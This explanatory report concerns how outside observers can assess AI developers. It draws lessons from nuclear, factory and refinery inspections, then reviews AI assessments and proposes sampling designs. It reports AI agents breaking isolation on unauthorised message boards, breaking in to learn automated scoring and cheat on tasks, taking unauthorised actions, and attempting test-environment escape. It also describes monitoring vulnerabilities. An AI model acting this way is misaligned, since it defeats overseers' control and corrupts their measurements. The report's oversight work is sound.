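The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* reports that the task force made 51 recommendations and that senior managers endorsed all but two. The agency required more thorough examinations of reactor vessels and gave its inspectors more training. GAO thought this left three weaknesses, because the NRC had no plans to improve how it spotted early signs of declining safety, decided whether to shut a plant down, or checked what plants did after an incident. The NRC disagreed with two of GAO's five recommendations, including one on finding problems early.

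Davis-Besse restarted in March 2004, but the NRC was not satisfied until 2009 that FirstEnergy had dealt with the organisational problems behind the incident.

### Two factory audits

Auditors usually spend a few days at most in a clothing factory. Two disasters in South Asia show why it matters whether their criteria cover a particular danger.

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. Locked exits and barred windows trapped many of them. Weeks earlier, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions, after visits by a local contractor. The certificate covered nine areas, including child labour, pay, and health and safety.

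A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire. The auditors could not have foreseen that, but the standard covered preparation for emergencies, whatever their cause. An exit that was open on the day of the audit may have been locked later, but barred windows are harder to explain this way. The auditors may not have recognised the danger, or may have had reasons to overlook it. Factories typically pay for their own certification, an arrangement that led to many false reports in the Gujarat audit experiment. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right.

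Seven months later, on 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them workers in the five clothing factories on its upper floors. Auditors had visited at least two of those factories for the Business Social Compliance Initiative, a scheme run by European retailers and importers that, unlike SA8000, did not issue certificates. Its audits covered matters such as pay, working hours and safety at work but did not test whether the building was structurally sound, so even a perfect audit could have missed the danger.

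A buyer who saw a good result for "health and safety" might reasonably have assumed that somebody had checked the building. The auditors' criteria did not include such a check, but few readers study the criteria behind a result.

Large cracks appeared in the building the day before it collapsed. A bank on a lower floor sent its staff home. Factory managers, however, ordered their workers back in, and an auditor who had left months earlier could not stop them.

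After the collapse, clothing brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which brought in structural engineers. The engineers inspected more than a thousand factories, found tens of thousands of hazards, and had some buildings evacuated. The earlier auditors had also visited many factories, but they were neither assigned nor trained to check the structures.

### All five BP refineries

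On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, urged BP to commission an independent review of safety at all its American refineries. Former US Secretary of State James Baker led the review panel, which published its report in January 2007.

The Baker Panel examined all five of BP's refineries in the United States. Panel members visited each site and held hundreds of interviews with people ranging from hourly workers to senior executives. Technical consultants reviewed how the refineries controlled hazardous processes. The panel surveyed the workforce about safety and received more than 7,000 replies.

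The panel examined every refinery, so BP could not influence the findings by choosing which ones the panel saw. The panel's methods also made up for each other's weaknesses. For example, a technical review can show that a pipe inspection is overdue, while interviews and surveys can show whether workers feel able to complain about it.

The panel found that each refinery had its own safety culture and some did much better than others. Visiting only the best one would have given too favourable a picture, and BP could have dismissed a report on Texas City alone as describing an exception. The panel found significant problems at all five refineries, which made it more likely that part of the cause lay higher up in BP. It had access to the executives and documents it needed to investigate that.

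It concluded that BP's leaders had given too little attention to process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. BP had relied heavily on injury rates, which mostly reflect common accidents such as falls, so they can be low even when a refinery is close to an explosion.

The panel's evidence was limited even for the refineries. The panel did not try to list every defect, and its technical reviews sampled equipment and records. The survey measured what people thought of safety, and people who did not respond may have had different opinions. The explosion had probably also changed how people behaved and what they were willing to say.

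The panel also could not draw conclusions about the rest of BP, because it had examined only the five refineries that made up one part of the company. Its remit did not include drilling, for instance. In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. Some of the weaknesses the panel found in BP's leadership may have affected drilling as well, but the panel had not looked for evidence of this.

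The panel also tried to make sure its report had an effect by recommending that BP's board appoint an independent monitor to report on the refineries' progress every year for at least five years. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had the authority to follow up in this way but did so too slowly.

### How the failures differ

The table separates five possible causes. The auditors may not have been assigned to look (scope), or may have looked in the wrong places (sampling). They may have failed to recognise what they saw (skill), had reasons not to report it (incentives), or known about the problem without getting anyone to fix it (inaction).

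| Case | Access | What was missed or left unfixed | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | Supervisors with access to managers and internal reports, and power to demand changes | The danger of rapid growth, then known weaknesses in liquidity and interest-rate risk | Skill until 2021, then inaction |
| Davis-Besse | Resident inspectors with access to the plant and its records | Corrosion of the reactor lid | Skill and inaction; sampling in the 2001 inspection |
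| Ali Enterprises | Short visits by a contractor | Barred windows and possibly locked exits | Skill or incentives |
| Rana Plaza | Audits of individual factories in the building | A building that could not safely hold them | Scope |
| Baker Panel | All five US refineries, executives and a workforce survey | Safety in BP's other businesses | Scope |

These failures call for different remedies. Structural engineers could have found the danger at Rana Plaza, but more expert inspectors would not have helped at Silicon Valley Bank, because its supervisors had already found the problems.

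These cases cannot show how often inspections fail, because people investigate disasters much more thoroughly than uneventful years. When an inspector's question leads to a repair, there may be no accident, and so nobody writes a report.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Staff at a nuclear plant typically write thousands of problem reports a year, and the inspectors at Davis-Besse did not know which would matter. To judge how badly the inspectors did, we would want to know how many other plants had leaks, clogged filters and acid deposits but no corroded reactor lid.

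Inspections have also worked. By the end of November 2001, they had found cracks in the tubes at every other plant of the same design as Davis-Besse. Cases chosen before the outcome is known are better evidence than disasters or successes picked afterwards. The studies of unannounced hospital inspections and of Gujarat's factory audits chose their cases in advance, and both found some benefit.

Even at Davis-Besse, an inspector prevented one problem from getting worse. In December 1998, the plant planned to repair a leaking valve without removing the insulation around it. After the inspector asked how the staff would check for acid corrosion underneath, they took the insulation off and found a second leak that ran three quarters of the way round the joint. The inspection report praised the plant for its efforts, but its summary didn't mention that the inspector had prompted them. The task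 force noticed this only because it was searching old reports for the causes of a much bigger failure.

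## What have completed assessments of AI developers been able to conclude?

Outsiders have inspected banks and nuclear plants for decades but have assessed AI developers for only a few years. The evaluators recently embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI have not yet reported, but METR has completed several other assessments, with widely varying kinds of access.

### Four developers in one month

The assessment with the widest scope is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as companies, rather than testing one model before release. METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

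Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model writes while working through a problem). The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

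METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the AI agents it assessed plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but did not have the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected that to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

This conclusion covers four companies as a group. METR tried not to invite comparisons between them, so a reader cannot tell whether one company monitors its agents much better than another. The evidence is also uneven. METR tested the models itself but relied partly on the companies' own descriptions of their monitoring. Outside researchers stress-tested internal monitoring at Anthropic in time for the report to use their findings, and later at OpenAI. METR reports that they found new vulnerabilities each time.

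METR let any company withdraw silently, for any reason, until the company had approved the release of its information. A fifth company could therefore have joined and withdrawn without appearing in the list of four participants. A company that had received an alarming private report would have had the strongest reason to withdraw.

Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits this judgement was subjective. Some supporting details were removed without a note. METR also needed fairly strong grounds to object to a redaction, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main argument. It says that its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced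 such choices, but it stands by its conclusions.

The omissions from METR's report all favour the companies, although most careful writers would leave out a weak claim on a side issue. The report is therefore better evidence for the dangers it describes than for the absence of others. However, the companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response.

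### Reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports

METR has also reviewed reports in which Anthropic argues that a particular risk from its models is low. The first, in October 2025, concerned the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which Anthropic considered "very low but not negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts.

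In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR again received the unredacted text, including five passages missing from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. A reviewer who has seen both versions can tell the public whether the missing passages matter, but the company still decides which argument to make and which evidence to offer.

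Anthropic's February risk report argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published on 8 May 2026, METR agreed with that conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it.

Anthropic could no longer rely on most of its tests of how well models work alone, because the models scored too close to the maximum. It mainly used a survey of 16 of its staff instead. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

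Eleven of the 16 participants chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic followed up with the other five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

One of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person was clearly answering a different question, but METR objected that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that, after follow-up, 15 answers were below 50 per cent and one was missing. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and wrote an updated review on that assumption, but recommends that readers use the original review.

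Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied a higher risk. If any of the other 11 had also misread the question, nobody would have found out, so the follow-up could only make the model look less capable. METR had no reason to think Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

The answer options were a bigger problem, because someone who thought the chance was 1 per cent would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 49 per cent. METR rated this a significant issue because the answers left the risk anywhere between zero and 50 per cent. METR's own randomised trials with software developers also led it to doubt that staff can judge how AI affects their work, and it gave this doubt the same rating.

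METR rated the sample size and the framing as minor issues. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, a level on Anthropic's scale of AI risk, and according to its opening line, Anthropic would use the answers to rule that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording could nudge people to understate what the model could do.

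A rough calculation supports METR's ranking of these problems. If Anthropic had picked 16 staff at random and all had given the same answer, it could have said with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 17 per cent of its staff disagreed. With 160 unanimous answers, the figure would have been under 2 per cent. But both figures are about what staff believe, and asking more staff does not help if they share a mistaken view of the model or all use "unlikely" to mean 49 per cent.

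METR also found two gaps in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology, without explicitly arguing for this. It also assumed the danger would arrive only with full automation, but METR pointed out that progress could speed up dramatically if AI did all the engineering and experiments while people still chose the overall direction.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from elsewhere. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. METR says it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic without this evidence. Public use cannot provide the same reassurance about a model that a company has not released.

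The February report and METR's review covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and METR noted that they did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. In a reply reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei later wrote that Anthropic first had models of that class in February. So when the review came out in May, its conclusion did not cover Anthropic's most capable models.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review but did not use it, and it redacted nothing. It also let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if a veto had kept the review from appearing. By contrast, nobody would have noticed a silent exit from the Frontier Risk Report.

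### The reviews of October and November 2026

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* raised the company's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research "low", though with less confidence than before. METR reviewed the section on misalignment on 20 October and the one on automated research on 5 November. According to a heading in thezvi, which probably refers to the October review, METR questioned Anthropic's methods but affirmed that the risk was low.

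For the November review, METR had much better evidence than a staff survey. It worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The review was separate from METR's new role as an embedded evaluator.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's summary of what it could see. This included test scores for unreleased models, computing power used in training, headcount, spending on AI agents and the amount of code that staff produced. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, but particularly sensitive topics were off limits. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

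METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very uncertain about this figure and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. According to Infobae, METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, also with a lot of uncertainty.

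A little earlier, Anthropic had reported the acceleration as 1.7 times in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, while METR estimated 1.9 times from the same kind of test scores. METR explained that its figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. An outsider who looked only at public models would have underestimated the acceleration.

Staff gave far higher figures. In informal polls and interviews, those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered them with little effort, and because one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

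The review bears directly on a claim in Anthropic's August report. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the report said that Anthropic's models had not reached the threshold the company has set, at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic plans to have stricter security and monitoring in place by then. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values on both sides of the threshold. If AI caused 80 per cent of the extra speed, a simple calculation puts its contribution at about 1.8 times the old pace, just below the threshold. Thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thought Anthropic had probably crossed it.

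METR could reach a conclusion about the whole company, without generalising from one team, because it had scores for the company's models and records covering all of its research. But that conclusion is about the speed of the company's research, which can increase whether or not staff respond to alarms.

Readers also have to take much of METR's report on trust. METR gave Anthropic about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He added that METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions, and that many of them matched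 his own.

His reason is plausible, since a list of what speeds up research would help any rival. It is hard to guess whether the redactions made the company look better or worse. A doubling of the pace may alarm people who worry about safety, but it may also please investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Six days on one incident

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in examined a much narrower subject in much more depth. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how OpenAI's agents behaved over about a week in July. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had seven questions to answer.

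They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

For the first two visits, OpenAI searched for signs of intrusion and supplied about 285 transcripts. Agents selected this way would look like attackers. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. This rule was simpler and much less likely to bias the sample.

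The investigators also estimated how complete their records were, more precisely than most outside assessors can. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. Many transcripts had gaps, so they had a little over 90 per cent of the activity itself.

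But the three investigators could not read it all, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). They had AI agents do most of the reading and could only spot-check the agents' analysis, which ran to well over a thousand pages. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' work was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident".

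The reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that also ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which may have made the attackers look better than they were. The investigators did not catch it lying, but could not rule this out. Because they had nearly all the records, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from how well the records were read rather than from sampling. They note that they could not have finished such an investigation in the time available without AI.

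Their main conclusions are about the agents. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have been mainly trying to learn how OpenAI's automated scoring worked so that they could cheat on tasks that were often impossible.

The investigators drew almost no conclusions about OpenAI as a company. Their agreement excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. It also excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR had proposed that such investigations ask whether an incident is part of a wider pattern and how the behaviour arose in training, but neither was among the seven questions. OpenAI asked for one that METR had not proposed, on whether the test had contributed to the behaviour.

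Some of these omissions were unavoidable in six days. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months. The report does refute any claim that OpenAI kept its agents isolated during those tests. Several researchers also told the investigators that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. This suggests a wider problem, but the investigators had no mandate to determine its extent.

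### Grades for whole companies

Other assessments cover far more of each company but in much less depth. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade developers. The December 2025 edition rated eight companies on 35 indicators, and none scored higher than C+. The experts worked mainly from public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire.

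The index compares companies openly, which METR avoided in its report on four developers. But a company could raise its grade by publishing a better policy, without changing how its teams work, and a careful company that publishes little could get a poor grade. So the grades are better evidence of what companies promise and disclose than of what their engineers do.

### Counting incidents

California's suit against OpenAI cites 80 incidents. If these happened as described, they are enough to refute a claim that the company's systems never get out of control, but they do not show how often the systems do so.

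The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = opportunities for failure × failure rate × share of failures that somebody finds

Suppose two developers each run a million agents. At the first, one agent in 10,000 goes wrong, and the developer finds 80 per cent of the failures. At the second, eight in 10,000 go wrong, but the developer finds only 10 per cent of the failures. Both would record 80 incidents, although failures are eight times as common at the second. If the second developer improved its monitoring, its count would rise and it would look worse than the first.

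After disclosing three break-ins by its models during tests, the earliest in April 2026, Anthropic kept looking and found a fourth from January, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. METR has agreed to investigate all four.

It can also be unclear what to count. The Hugging Face break-in is one incident, or about 700 if each agent that took part counts separately. In the second case, the failure rate depends on which agents the 700 are compared with. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests, so only a few per cent joined the attack. The share was nearly 60 per cent among agents that used the message board, and over 90 per cent among the 533 that were on the board at least four hours before the attack began. All three figures are correct, but the first best shows how common the behaviour was,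 and the last best shows what agents did once they had found each other.

Even when researchers know exactly how many runs they made, the failure rate they measure may not apply elsewhere. In one simulated research task in the study *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took unauthorised action in 19 of 20 runs. The researchers chose scenarios likely to expose failures. They warn that 20 runs per model in such scenarios cannot support a general safety ranking, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026).

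Calculating a failure rate from California's 80 incidents would require knowing how many agents OpenAI ran over the same period, how many of them could have caused such an incident, and how thoroughly anyone looked for incidents. OpenAI holds most of those records. Comparing its rate with another developer's would require the same information from both and an agreed definition of "incident".

### The widest claim each assessment supports

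| Assessment | Access | Widest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and non-public information from four developers over one month | In early 2026, agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments |
| METR's May 2026 review | Anthropic's risk report, survey questions, summaries of follow-ups and other internal evidence | Anthropic's evidence did not establish that the risk was very low, although other evidence suggested it was for Opus 4.6 and weaker models |
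| METR's November 2026 review | Eleven weeks with company-wide research data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks |
| Wijk and colleagues on the Hugging Face break-in | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and nine researchers | How the agents behaved in one incident, and that OpenAI had failed to isolate them |
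| AI Safety Index | Public documents and questionnaires | How developers compare in what they promise and disclose |
| California's incident count | Incidents that came to light | Failures of this kind have happened repeatedly at OpenAI, if the incidents are as described |

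## How could observation be designed to cover a whole developer?

None of these assessments examined a set of teams chosen to represent a whole developer. Before the first visit, an observer who wants to do that has to decide what to claim, what the claim covers, which teams to see and when, and what to do after finding a fault.

### Stating the claim and listing what it covers

Small differences in wording can change the answer. If the invented developer's four deficient teams launch only 1 per cent of its agents, 90 per cent of its teams monitor their agents, but 99 per cent of its agents have a monitor. The observer has to decide at the start whether the conclusion will be about teams or agents. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly recommends that evaluators testing models state what kind of claim their test supports and how closely what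 they tested matches that claim.

The observer then needs a list of everything the claim covers. For a whole developer, the list consists of teams, training runs, contractors and internal deployments (AI systems that only the company's staff use).

The developer will usually write the first version, so the observer should compare it with records the company keeps for other reasons. Payroll might show 620 technical staff when the listed teams have only 590, and somebody would have to explain what the other 30 do. Records of computing use can reveal a training run that nobody listed, and access records can reveal contractors who aren't on the payroll but can open the model weights. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company that can't account for all its computing may not fully understand its own activities, or may be trying to mislead the auditor.

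As with other records, the observer can trace a random sample of computing jobs rather than every one. If listed teams ran all 59 jobs in a random sample, the observer can have 95 per cent confidence that unlisted teams ran fewer than 5 per cent of all jobs. A small secret project could account for far less than that, so the observer should also trace each of the largest jobs.

These checks are better at catching forgotten teams than hidden ones, because the company keeps the records. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits at the second of their four levels cannot detect undisclosed training runs. At the third level, auditors could use a full account of the company's computing to confirm that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed size. But in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought this level was at least a year from being practical, even with heavy investment.

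### Grouping the teams and drawing the sample

Next, the observer sorts the teams by risk into *strata*, groups of similar units that they sample separately. The sorting could depend, for example, on whether a team's agents can reach the internet or its members can open the model weights. The observer should do this with a written rule, because a developer that did the sorting could put a troubled team in the low-risk group, where few teams get a visit.

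The observer then picks teams at random from each group. Suppose the 40-team developer has 8 high-risk, 12 medium-risk and 20 low-risk teams, and the observer can visit 18. In the table, compliance is the average share of safety checks that the visited teams passed.

| Risk group | Teams | Teams visited | Compliance | Teams that each visit represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 8 | 95% | 1 |
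| Medium | 12 | 6 | 85% | 2 |
| Low | 20 | 4 | 70% | 5 |

The plain average of the 18 visited teams is 86 per cent. This is too high for the whole company, because high-risk teams account for 8 of the 18 visits but only 8 of the 40 teams. To correct this, the observer weights each group by its real size:

(8 × 95 + 12 × 85 + 20 × 70) ÷ 40 = 79.5 per cent

The chance of finding a deficient team depends on its risk group. Suppose two medium-risk and two low-risk teams run agents unmonitored. The observer has a 23 per cent chance of missing both medium-risk teams and a 63 per cent chance of missing both low-risk teams. Multiplying these gives a 14 per cent chance of missing all four, and so an 86 per cent chance of visiting at least one. The next table compares this plan with a simple random draw of 18 teams from all 40.

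| Deficient teams | Chance of visiting at least one, by risk group | Chance with a simple random draw |
|---|---|---|
| One high-risk team | 100% | 45% |
| Four medium-risk teams | 97% | 92% |
| Two medium-risk and two low-risk teams | 86% | 92% |
| Four low-risk teams | 62% | 92% |

The observer is certain to visit every high-risk team but is less likely to find trouble in low-risk ones. That is worthwhile if a failure in a high-risk team would do far more harm and the teams are grouped correctly. But a team classed as low-risk that gave its agents internet access last month is now high-risk, and it is still in the group that gets the fewest visits. Visiting nine low-risk teams instead of four would raise the chance of finding trouble among them from 62 to 93 per cent, but would bring the total to 23 visits.

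The plan also barely improves the estimate of average compliance. If teams within each group typically differ from the group's average by 10 points, the weighted estimate has a typical error of 2.4 points, compared with 2.5 for the simple random draw. Most of the 2.4-point error comes from using four teams to represent 20. Dividing the 18 visits roughly in proportion to group size (four, five and nine) would cut the error to about 1.8 points, but the observer would then skip half the high-risk teams.

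### Timing the visits

If observers always come in the same month, teams can prepare, and the observers never see the rest of the year's work. Observers should therefore pick their visit dates at random, from both quiet weeks and the weeks before a launch.

It is less clear how much surprise visits help. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) compared announced inspections at 11 Danish hospitals with inspections at 12 others that came about three months before staff expected them. Full compliance with the standards was 0.6 percentage points lower on the surprise visits, a difference that could easily be chance. But the hospitals knew that the results would not be published or affect their accreditation, so they had little reason to prepare for an announced visit. An AI developer that expects a public report has more reason to prepare.

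The Danish trial also shows why an observer should not rely too much on an assumed intraclass correlation. Ehlers and colleagues planned for a value of 0.01 between hospitals and found 0.11. By the design-effect formula, their 16,202 measurements gave about as much information as 200 independent ones, while the plan implied about 2,000. An observer at a developer could recalculate the correlation after the first few visits and, if it is high, make shorter visits to more teams.

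Different subjects also need different timetables. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-changing matters such as safety culture periodically, reviewing major changes when a new release or serious incident occurs, and using software to monitor settings that can change daily.

### Widening the search after a finding

If the observer finds a deficient team, the developer may call it an exception. The observer should therefore decide before the first visit how far to widen the search after such a finding. For example, the observer could commit to visiting eight more low-risk teams if any low-risk team runs agents unmonitored.

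Suppose four of the 20 low-risk teams were deficient and the first four visits had found one of them. Eight more random visits would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of the other three. If all eight of those teams were careful, the observer would have some evidence that the problem was limited.

The rule should also require a search for the cause. If the team copied its settings from a shared template, the observer should check every team that used the template, whatever its risk group.

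### Observers in the cockpit

Airlines already place observers across a whole operation. The US aviation regulator's guidance, *Line Operations Safety Audits* (FAA, 2006), describes a voluntary programme in which trained observers sit in the cockpit on scheduled flights. The observers record the problems crews meet, the mistakes crews make and how crews deal with both.

The observers divide their flights among the airline's fleets roughly in proportion to each fleet's departures. Each fleet should get at least 50 observations, covering as many different crews as possible.

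Watching many crews helps separate local problems from general ones. If 5 per cent of crews make a certain mistake when preparing to land, the FAA suggests that those crews may have a problem. If half of them make it, the procedure is probably at fault. An observer who stayed with one crew could see the mistake many times without knowing which explanation was right.

Even 50 flights give only a rough estimate of how often something happens. If 16 per cent of them had an unstable approach to the runway, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. In the FAA's example, an airline finds such approaches on 16 per cent of flights, changes its procedures, finds them on 12 per cent three years later and concludes that the changes worked. But with 300 flights in each audit, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six even if the true rate had not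 changed.

Most of the observers are the airline's own pilots, but they also observe fleets they don't fly, which gives them a wider view of the airline's operations. Typically 10 to 20 per cent of observers come from other airlines, because outsiders notice hazards that staff have stopped seeing. A developer could send each team a pair of observers, one an insider who knows the tools and the other an outsider who has worked at other developers.

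The programme protects crews so that they behave normally. Observers leave out names, dates and flight numbers, and the airline promises not to use the results to discipline anyone. Pilots who thought managers were spying on them might give what the FAA calls an "angel" performance.

Some of these rules would not suit a public judgement of an AI developer. A crew can refuse an observer, who then takes another flight and asks no questions. If teams at a developer could do the same, the worst teams could avoid observation, so the observer should at least record and publish the number of refusals. Anonymity would also be difficult, because somebody would have to identify a team whose unmonitored agents could reach the model weights. Airlines also don't have to share their results with the FAA, but the public would expect to see at least a summary of a developer's results.

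The FAA advises airlines to wait at least a year after a major accident before observing pilots, because they will be too sensitive to observation to behave normally. By that advice, observers would have had to stay out of OpenAI until at least July 2027, a year after the Hugging Face break-in. AI systems change too quickly for that wait. An observer who arrives sooner can compare what they see with records from before the incident.

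Flights are also more alike than research projects, which makes it easier to give observers a standard form. The FAA thinks the programme's way of classifying hazards and errors could work in other high-risk jobs, but only after experts have studied the work and identified what can go wrong. Experts on AI development would have to do this before observers in different teams could record comparable results.

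### Following one model from training to release

Hospital inspectors retrace a patient's care through each department to find problems within each step and in how the departments' work fits together, much as financial auditors follow a transaction in a walkthrough. The Joint Commission's *Tracer Methodology Fact Sheet* calls these exercises "tracers". Inspectors can also trace a whole system, such as emergency management.

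Tracers may be stricter than ordinary inspections. In the trial reported in *An empirical test of accreditation patient journey surveys* (Greenfield, Hinchcliff and colleagues), 17 Australian healthcare organisations went through both. According to the trial's summary, tracers gave most items lower ratings. *Patient Journey and Tracer Methodologies* (Hinchcliff, Glennie and colleagues, 2017) describes a smaller difference, with the two methods agreeing on nearly three quarters of the ratings and the tracer's rating lower in about 90 per cent of the rest. In both accounts, the methods gave different results on which organisations should pass. There was no third measurement to show which was right, so the tracers may have found real problems or just been harsher.

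Greenfield and colleagues concluded that tracers should add to ordinary inspections, not replace them, partly because tracers were worse at assessing management and support services. Hinchcliff and colleagues report that some inspectors in Canada complained of "virtual, synthetic tracers", in which inspectors who were short of time relied on what staff told them instead of observing care or checking records.

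An observer at an AI developer could trace one model from training to release, checking each handover on the way:

- Before training, managers approve a plan. The observer compares it with the data, rewards and computing that the training team used.
- Staff often use a new model internally before the public can. The observer checks who allowed this, what the model could reach and which monitors were running.
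- The testing team examines a particular version. The observer checks that it is the same version that the company later releases.
- The release board receives the test results. The observer compares the originals with what the board members read.
- After release, the observer checks that the promised filters run on every route by which people can use the model, including those for contractors.

Suppose the testing team finds that the model tried to escape its test environment in 3 of 200 runs. A manager summarises this as "rare anomalies", and the board approves the release without asking what they were. An observer in either the testing team or the boardroom would see competent people doing their jobs. The tracer would show that a serious warning was lost in the summary, much as one was in the inspection reports on Davis-Besse.

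For their second level, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors compare statistical signatures of the tested and released models' behaviour to check that they are the same model. This would catch a late change that nobody had tested.

Which model the observer traces also matters. The Joint Commission tends to pick patients from high-risk areas, or ones whose treatment will reveal most about the hospital, rather than sampling at random. Hinchcliff and colleagues consider it unresolved how to choose patients who represent the whole organisation. A developer's flagship model probably gets the most careful treatment, so an observer might trace it along with one model that only staff use and another drawn at random from the records of computing use.

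### Evidence from teams that nobody visits

The plan for the 40-team developer leaves 22 teams without a visit. The observer can still learn something about them from surveys, incident logs, private reports and records of what AI agents did.

A confidential survey can reach every team, as the Baker Panel's did at BP's refineries, and can show which teams to visit next. The main problem is that people who don't reply may have different views. Suppose 600 of a developer's 1,000 employees reply, and 90 per cent of them say they would report a safety problem. Depending on the views of the other 400, the share among all employees could be anywhere from 54 to 94 per cent. Employees who fear that a manager could identify them may also answer less honestly, so an outside body should collect the replies and withhold results for very small teams.

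Incident logs also cover all teams, but they include only failures somebody found, so they are more useful for deciding where to look than for comparing teams. In the airline programme, the organisers can schedule more observed flights at an airport if pilots' reports suggest trouble there.

A private channel for reporting to the observer can reveal things that no list or log contains, such as a project that managers left out. These reports don't show how common a problem is, and some senders may be mistaken or have a grudge. The observer can therefore treat each report as a reason to investigate, and keep any resulting visits out of the estimate of average compliance.

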